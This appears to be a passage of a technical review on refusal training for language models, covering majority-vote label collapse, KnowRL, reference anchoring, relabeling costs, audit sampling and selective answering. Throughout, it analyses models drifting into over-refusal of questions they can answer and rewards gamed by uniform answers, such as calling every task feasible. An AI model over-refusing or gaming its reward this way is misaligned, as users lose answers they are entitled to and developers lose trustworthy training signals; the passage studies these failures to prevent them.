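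Collapse can also happen in a loop with separate rounds. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on its own consensus answers, used the updated model to generate new ones, and repeated the process, but accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the small model's samples were too similar to reveal its early mistakes.

#### Why the number of questions matters

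In experiments by He and colleagues, whether majority-vote training collapsed depended on the size of the dataset. They trained for 600 steps on each of several subsets, which ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues likewise saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a math competition. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, after which training had little left to change.

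Stability on a small set doesn't make the labels right. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, and agreement kept rising. The model still improved on separate math tests, but for refusal training the labeling would fail completely, since all 32 problems would look known.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. Training makes each question's preferred answer more certain, but it also changes parameters that all the questions share, such as a general preference for one answer. With $N$ questions, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, while the shared parameters receive a signal from all of them. More questions therefore give the shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers become fixed. In a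 simplified model with two possible answers, collapse begins at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^*/F(a)\right]}$$

questions. Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, and $\delta$ is the small random push that starts the shared preference. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a question with starting confidence $a$ becomes more certain, and $F^*$ is the highest speed possible.

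In Ding's simulations, collapse began when $\lambda^2 N \ln[F^*/F(a)]$ reached about 2.6. With three samples per question and an invented $\lambda$ of 0.1, a model that starts by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time collapses at about 510 questions. One that starts at 73% collapses at about 4,500, and one that starts above 79% doesn't collapse at any number of questions. The risk of collapse is thus highest for uncertain questions, which are the ones refusal training is about.

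Ding tested the idea on a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models). Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again. The formula is less useful for prediction, because forecasts based on the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the drift toward one answer, but the model then collapsed in another way and still lost accuracy.

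"I don't know" could be an especially strong shared preference, since it is a possible response to every question. If a script counts refusals as votes, every group in which refusals win pushes the model toward that same response. This is an inference from Ding's model, which didn't include refusals.

#### Remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with reference answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so the small held-out set was enough to choose when to stop. In refusal training, the model would also have to be forced to answer the held-out questions, because its accuracy under an ordinary prompt can fall just from refusing more often.

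They also tried fixed labels, taking majority votes from the original model once and training against them. Training was much more stable than with votes renewed at every step, and performance was comparable. This is close to a direct test of single-pass labeling against constant relabeling, and relabeling brought no clear benefit. In *TruthRL*, by contrast, adding stored labels to the ternary reward reduced the share of correct answers. The results may differ because *TruthRL* checks new answers against references, which can show that the model has learned something, while a new vote only shows which answer the model currently gives most often.

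One version of *Co-rewarding* gets its labels from a reference model whose weights slowly follow those of the model in training. The labels improve as the model learns, but a sudden change in the model can't immediately change its own rewards. The labels were less accurate when the reference model stayed fixed. Another version compares answers to a question with answers to a rewording of it.

Training on easier questions also delayed collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, ranked by the starting model's accuracy or by the agreement among its answers, and the model kept improving over three passes. This remedy suits refusal training poorly because it removes most of the questions that the model should learn to refuse. Selecting by agreement also keeps questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

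The most direct solution is to obtain some reference answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaced selected majority labels with true ones and found that choosing them well substantially reduced collapse. Its best strategy tended to pick questions whose majority answer was wrong. To make the comparison fair, the paper restricted simpler strategies, such as picking at random or by entropy, to questions with wrong majority answers. A developer can't apply that restriction without the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simpler strategies would work in practice.

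### KnowRL and judgments of feasibility

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) applied a consensus reward to a model's judgments of its own abilities. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. Each phase of task writing produces about 50 to 60 tasks. The tasks with the most agreement can serve as examples in later prompts, so the model's judgments also influence its future training data.

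Kale and Dhami ran 30 iterations and tested the models every five. The self-agreement test measures whether a model classifies feasible and infeasible tasks the same way it did when it wrote them. SelfAware is an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, scored with F1.

| Iterations | Llama 3.1 8B, self-agreement | Llama 3.1 8B, SelfAware F1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, self-agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfAware F1 |
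|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6% | 56.1% | 39.2% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 36.8% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 64.9% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 58.7% | 45.8% | 65.9% |
| 15 | 41.1% | 61.8% | 46.7% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 42.1% | 62.3% | 46.8% | 67.9% |
| 25 | 43.1% | 63.1% | 48.0% | 68.2% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 68.3% |

The paper's main gains, 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1, are relative, and for Llama they amount to 9.6 and 7 percentage points. Most of the improvement came early, and scores barely changed between iterations 25 and 30. Kale and Dhami stopped there because they had no more computing power, and they leave open whether the loop had reached a limit.

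The test is also too small to show whether the loop reaches a limit. With 500 tasks, a self-agreement score near 43% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a further gain of one point over five iterations would be indistinguishable from no gain.

The scores in KnowRL measure how well a model judges whether it can do a task, not whether it knows particular facts. A model can correctly judge that it is able to name a composer's birthplace and still name the wrong city. The SelfAware dataset is closer to refusal training, but its unanswerable questions have no definite answer for anyone. KnowRL therefore doesn't show that consensus rewards can keep known/unknown labels accurate.

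The reward has the same flaw as majority voting, since a model that calls every task feasible gets the maximum reward. Kale and Dhami noticed early signs of this when the models began writing tasks that were easy to agree on because they were too simple, too complex, or contained words like "video". They filtered out such tasks, along with near-duplicates and badly formed ones. These filters may be why the SelfAware score kept rising, but the study didn't include a run without them.

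The appendix also gives a temperature of 0 for the eight judgments, which should make them almost identical and the reward almost always 1. If this setting is reported correctly, the model could hardly have learned much from the reward, and the gains would need another explanation.

### Fresh reward models and a fixed anchor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. As the main model changes, it produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and it may learn to produce responses that score well without being good. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on new responses and can refit the reward model between rounds, much as they would refit a correctness probe.

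People's preferences stay roughly the same while the model trains, so new data can bring the reward model closer to a fixed target. But a correctness probe's target changes as the model trains, so a guarantee for iterated RLHF wouldn't automatically apply to relabeling.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze repeated DPO with preferences from people or an external reward model. They keep the starting model as the reference in every round and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. They argue that maximizing reward alone gives extreme results, and note that a model that maximizes only a "safety reward" tends never to answer, like the model in the runaway example.

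The choice of reference model can determine whether the loop settles short of certainty. In He and colleagues' analysis, fully optimizing a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. With $\eta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80% after the first round. If the reference stays at the starting model, further rounds with the same reward leave the probability at 80%, which is a fixed point. If the reference moves to the latest model after each round, the probability rises to 92% after two rounds and 99.6% after five.

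The penalty has to be strong to keep confidence well below 100%. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the limit given by the formula is practically 100%. An anchor also doesn't correct wrong answers, so if the 60% answer is wrong, the loop still settles at 80% confidence in it. In refusal training, a fixed reference could likewise slow the spread of refusals without helping to identify the mistaken ones.

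### Plateaus and proof of convergence

Most of the encouraging evidence covers only a few rounds. The loops in Prasad et al. and Deng et al. had nearly stopped improving by the third round, and scores in KnowRL flattened after 25 iterations. These loops could have settled, but they could also be changing slowly or about to get worse.

Short runs can miss a later decline. If Shafayat and colleagues had stopped at 400 steps, they would have reported only gains. The repeated DPO runs in *TruthRL* improved three times and then got worse. A steady average can also hide changes in individual labels. If 500 questions move from known to unknown and another 500 move the other way, the unknown share stays the same even though 1,000 training targets have reversed.

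A developer can test for convergence more directly by training two copies of the same model on label sets that deliberately differ on, say, 400 questions, then relabeling the questions with each copy. If the new labels differ on only 100 questions, the loop has reduced the disagreement by three quarters. Training two more copies on identical labels would show how many of those 100 differences come from chance. None of the studies discussed here included this test.

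A small change can't reveal a distant second fixed point, so one run should start from a model that already refuses far too much. If that run ends with about the same labels as the ordinary run, the loop can recover from over-refusal, at least from that starting point. Both runs could still settle on the same wrong labels, so the developer also has to compare forced answers with reference answers.

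## What renewal costs and how to choose the interval

Asking a model thousands of questions ten times each can take more computing power than the training that follows. How often a developer can relabel depends mainly on the number and length of the answers each labeling needs.

### A labeling budget

Researchers estimate computing cost in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. *LLMCarbon* (2023) gives the usual rules for a model with $P$ parameters (adjustable weights) that processes $D$ tokens:

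$$\text{generating text} \approx 2PD, \qquad \text{training} \approx 6PD$$

According to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to compute the output and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights.

In the TriviaQA experiments, Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 87,622 questions, then fine-tuned on 10,000 examples for three passes. Assume a model with 8 billion parameters, 50 tokens per answer and 100 tokens per training example:

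$$\text{labeling: } 876{,}220 \times 50 \times 2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 7.0 \times 10^{17}$$

$$\text{training: } 10{,}000 \times 100 \times 3 \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{17}$$

One labeling pass therefore costs about five times as much as the training it serves.

The estimate leaves out the prompts. Zhu and colleagues put three example questions before each real one. If each prompt is 150 tokens long, processing it once and reusing the result for all ten answers adds $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations across all the prompts. Processing it again for every answer would instead add ten times as many.

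Answer length matters even more. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, a labeling pass takes $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 100 times the compute used for training. Operation counts also understate labeling time, because a model writes its answers one token at a time but can process a whole training example at once.

The simplest way to reduce compute is to label fewer questions. Labeling a random 20,000 instead of all 87,622 would take $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ floating-point operations, about as many as the fine-tuning. The developer would then have fewer questions to choose from, which matters for methods like CRaFT that keep only a small part of the pool.

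### What the other schedules cost

The table applies the same assumptions to the other schedules.

| Procedure | Operations (× 10<sup>17</sup>) | Compared with fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 1.4 | 1 |
| One labeling pass, then fine-tuning | 8.5 | 6 times |
| Trial run and second labeling pass (CRaFT), then fine-tuning | 15.6 | 11 times |
| Five rounds of labeling and fine-tuning | 42 | 29 times |
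| GRPO on 10,000 questions | 16 | 11 times |
| Refitting a correctness probe once and scoring every question | 0.8 | 0.6 times |

CRaFT's trial run, which trains on 1,000 questions, takes $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, about 2% as many as the second labeling pass that follows.

The GRPO row uses the settings from *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which are 10,000 questions, five responses to each, and eight passes through the data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts GRPO's compute as generating the responses, scoring them with the reference model and updating the weights. By the rules above, these steps take about 10 operations per parameter per token.

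This GRPO run produces 400,000 responses, fewer than half as many as one TriviaQA labeling pass, yet it tests every question eight times. Generating them takes a fifth of the compute, and GRPO needs them for training anyway, so the up-to-date labels require no extra compute. The real run used more compute than the table shows, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 256 tokens for two of their models and 2,048 for the third.

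#### Probe refits

The last row is for a developer who samples and grades ten new answers to each of 1,500 questions, refits the probe, and scores all 87,622 questions by having the model read each one once, at an assumed 50 tokens per question. The new answers take $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and reading the questions takes $7.0 \times 10^{16}$. Fitting the probe takes almost no compute.

Frequent refits can still take up most of the compute in a short run. In the harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the current model reprocessed 1,500 stored texts after every training step. If the texts averaged 200 tokens, each refit took about $4.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations with an 8-billion-parameter model. A training step processed 16 responses and 16 ordinary answers, which took about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, so each refit used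 roughly nine times as much compute as a step. Refitting every ten steps would have made the total compute for refitting and training about equal, but the experiments didn't include that schedule.

#### Grading

Zhu and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer, a check that needs almost no computing power. Longer free-text answers usually need another language model to grade them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this during training, and running it took up four of the eight processors in their machine.

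If a grader of that size reads 100 tokens per answer, grading a full TriviaQA pass takes $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 18 times as many as generating the answers. A developer can reduce this by grading each distinct answer to a question only once and sending the grader only answers that fail a simple text match.

A strict grader can also cause over-refusal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the grader they used for testing, gpt-oss-20b, with human judgments of 300 outputs. The grader rejected 25 correct answers and accepted only one output that wasn't correct. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a true correctness rate of 0.55 is measured as 0.495, which puts the question just below a threshold of 0.5.

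### Cheaper ways to renew labels

#### Stopping early

With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5, five right answers settle the label as "known" and six wrong answers as "unknown". The developer can stop sampling there and get the same label that all ten samples would have given. A question the model always gets right then needs five samples, one it always gets wrong needs six, and one it gets right half the time needs 8.3 on average.

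Reducing the number of samples further means accepting some errors. The method in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) stops sampling once the most common answer is very likely to stay in the lead. It used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and up to 7.9 times fewer. But it was built to choose an answer, and a developer can't tell from the leading answer alone whether the correctness rate is above a threshold.

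A developer who checks after every sample and stops at the first convincing result will also be wrong more often than an ordinary confidence interval implies. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes stopping rules that stay valid however often the developer checks. *BARS* (2026) uses one such rule, which flags questions for which the sample budget is too small to identify the most common answer reliably. In refusal training, these questions could go into the borderline group, but this suggestion is untested.

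#### Relabeling borderline questions

If a quarter of the TriviaQA questions were borderline, relabeling only those would take about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, slightly more than the fine-tuning. The closest tests of this approach come from reinforcement learning, where researchers try to avoid sampling questions from which the model learns nothing.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) samples each question a few times, then uses the remaining samples on questions with a middling success rate. This range deliberately includes questions the model rarely gets right, because its performance on them is often about to improve, but excludes those it has nearly mastered. A developer relabeling questions for refusal training has the same reason to recheck those the model rarely answers correctly, since their "unknown" labels may be the next to become outdated.

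Other methods use past results or predictions. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each question's success rate and assigns fewer samples to very easy and very hard questions. GRESO, described in *Selective Rollout* (2026), uses rewards from earlier passes to predict which math questions will give no signal. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) predicts difficulty with a small separate model, and reached comparable performance with 31% to 34% of the samples that dynamic sampling needed. Dynamic sampling uses a lot of compute because it has to generate even the responses it discards, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out.

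These savings may not apply to refusal training, because the methods would also skip questions the model always refuses, even if it has since learned the answers.

#### Audit samples

A developer can also relabel a small random sample and renew the other labels only if enough of the sample's labels have changed. Relabeling 400 TriviaQA questions takes less than 0.5% of the work of relabeling the full set.

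If 10% of the 400 labels differ from the old ones, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.029$$

or about three percentage points. The true share of changed labels is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. But some of those labels would have changed anyway because of sampling noise, so the developer needs a baseline:

1. Before training, label the 400 questions twice with the starting model. The share of labels that differ is the noise level.
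2. After some training, label the same questions again, with the same prompt and number of samples. Use a forced-answer prompt every time.
3. Compare the new labels with one of the original sets.
4. If the disagreement is clearly above the noise level, relabel every question. If it isn't, continue training with the old labels.

The noise level has its own margin of error. If it is 10%, disagreement in an audit of 400 questions would need to reach about 15% to be clearly above the noise, or about 12% in an audit of 1,600. The developer should also count changes from unknown to known separately from changes in the other direction, because they call for opposite corrections.

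Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, show why the baseline matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 math problems and labeled a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. They then compared two labelings by dividing the number of problems both marked hard by the number either marked hard. Agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 samples per problem, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242.

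Most of the instability came from sampling noise. With 32 samples per problem, sets from separately trained models agreed at 0.751, while two sets from the same model agreed at 0.798. Sampling noise alone therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as there was between separately trained models, mostly on problems near the threshold. The noise may be different for a larger model answering factual questions, but a developer who doesn't compare two sets from the same model could still mistake it for an effect of training.

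Chakma and colleagues also found that combining yes-or-no labels can make matters worse. In each of five training runs, 145 to 150 hard problems earned at least one reward. Only 74 problems were left when they kept those rewarded in all five runs, and 228 when they kept those rewarded in at least one. In refusal training, a rule such as "unknown in every round" would likewise favor questions the model almost never answers correctly, and more so with each added round. Pooling the samples gives a better estimate, but only if they all come from the same version of the model.

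No study discussed here tests audit-triggered relabeling in refusal training. The case for it rests on ordinary sampling statistics and its low cost.

### Withholding answers without refusal training

A developer can avoid the loop altogether by letting the model answer every question and using a separate confidence score to decide which answers to show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this selective answering. They propose a version named TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), which has two stages:

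1. Train the model with GRPO to answer correctly. A correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, so the model has no reason to refuse.
2. Score each answer with a confidence estimator and withhold it if the score is below a threshold.

For the second stage, they tried the average probability of the answer's tokens, the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, semantic entropy over ten extra samples, and a correctness probe. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the response. After accuracy training, they refitted it using one graded answer per training question from the trained model. With 10,000 questions and the assumptions above, generating those answers takes about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations, around 1% of a full labeling pass.

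#### Comparing methods at the same answer rate

A model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguished coverage, the share of questions answered, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. A model trained to refuse has a single coverage and a single risk, so they set the threshold for selective answering to match that model's coverage, then compared the risks.

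They also split the risk into parts:

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $c$ is the coverage and $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the starting model would have gotten wrong.

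On TriviaQA, *TruthRL*'s advantage over selective answering came entirely from better answers. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the ternary reward answered 72.7% of the questions, and by the formula its risk in percentage points was 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2. Selective answering with the untrained model and semantic entropy had a risk of 54.7 − 0 − 32.6 = 22.1. The two methods were almost equally good at choosing which questions to withhold. The averages over three models and three question sets show the same pattern, with a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 84.3% for *TruthRL* and 84.6% for semantic entropy.

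#### Results against three training methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TAPS with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of a refusal during training. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. All four methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table gives the average risk, and the last two columns use a probe to estimate confidence.

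| Refusal-trained method | Its risk | Selective answering without training | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| *TruthRL*, refusal earns +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| *TruthRL*, refusal earns 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| *TruthRL*, refusal earns −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The R-Tuning row is the most relevant to single-pass labeling. A probe on the untrained model did better than training on stored labels, and TAPS beat R-Tuning in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. Relabeling might have helped R-Tuning, but it would have had to lower the risk by about eight points to catch up. The version of R-Tuning tested here adds "I am unsure" to the reference answer, so the result may not apply to methods that replace the answer with a refusal.

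The advantage over *TruthRL* is much less certain. TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average, but that average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The advantage over UCPO is larger, at 9.4 points, but about half of it comes from the two Qwen models on PopQA, where UCPO gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the questions it attempted.

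TAPS makes it much easier to choose how often the system answers, because the developer only has to move the threshold. Retraining *TruthRL* with the three rewards in the table changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions when refusals earned a higher reward. The same rewards gave much better control over coverage in the *TruthRL* paper's own test with retrieved text.

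#### What still has to be renewed

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often damaged the model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama. The refitted probe degraded less, which supports refitting a correctness probe after training. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test the old probe on the trained model, so they didn't directly measure the benefit of refitting.

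Their scores also exclude test questions where any compared method gave an unusable response, and they tested only short factual questions on models with up to 8 billion parameters. TAPS also doesn't teach the model itself to say "I don't know", so anyone who runs the model without the confidence estimator gets all its wrong answers too.

Adding a probe to a refusal-trained model doesn't give the same control. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried this with *TruthRL*, they could use the probe to withhold more answers, but not to recover answers the model had already refused to give.

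### Choosing a schedule

A developer who controls the whole system and needs only short factual answers should try selective answering first. It takes little effort to test and provides a baseline that refusal training should beat. If the model itself has to refuse, the interval depends on the training method.

For supervised training and DPO, it makes sense to count the interval in passes through the data and audit after each pass. If two audits in a row show no disagreement above the noise level, the developer can double the interval. If an audit shows disagreement clearly above that level, the developer should relabel everything and halve the interval. This rule of thumb is untested. Long intervals worked well in Lanchantin and colleagues' math runs, so frequent relabeling shouldn't be the default without evidence of drift.

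Judging by the harmfulness experiments, a probe used as a loss needs refitting during training, while one used as a reward without gradients can start frozen if the developer tests it regularly. The 50 updates in the table match the length of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs in which a frozen reward probe remained usable.

| Situation | Starting interval | Signal to watch | Sign of failure | Strength of evidence |
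|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short supervised run | Label once and leave out borderline questions | Forced answers to refused questions, before and after training | The model can correctly answer many of the questions it refuses | Moderate for filtering; no direct test against relabeling |
| Several DPO rounds | Relabel before each round if affordable; otherwise audit 400 questions | Label disagreement compared with the noise level | Refusals rise while forced-answer accuracy stays the same | Weak; no study isolates the effect of new labels |
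| Reinforcement learning | Every step, using the sampled responses and no stored labels | Share of groups with only refusals or only wrong answers | Refusals spread to questions the model can answer when forced | Moderate; *TruthRL* did worse with stored labels, but reports no repeated runs |
| Probe as reward | Keep the probe frozen, pass no gradient through it, and test it every 50 updates | AUROC on newly graded answers, separately for answered and refused questions | The reward rises but graded accuracy doesn't | Weak for refusal; most evidence concerns harmfulness |
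| Selective answering | Refit the probe and reset the threshold after each change to the model | Risk at the chosen coverage | Risk rises at the same coverage | Moderate for short factual questions; one study with three models |
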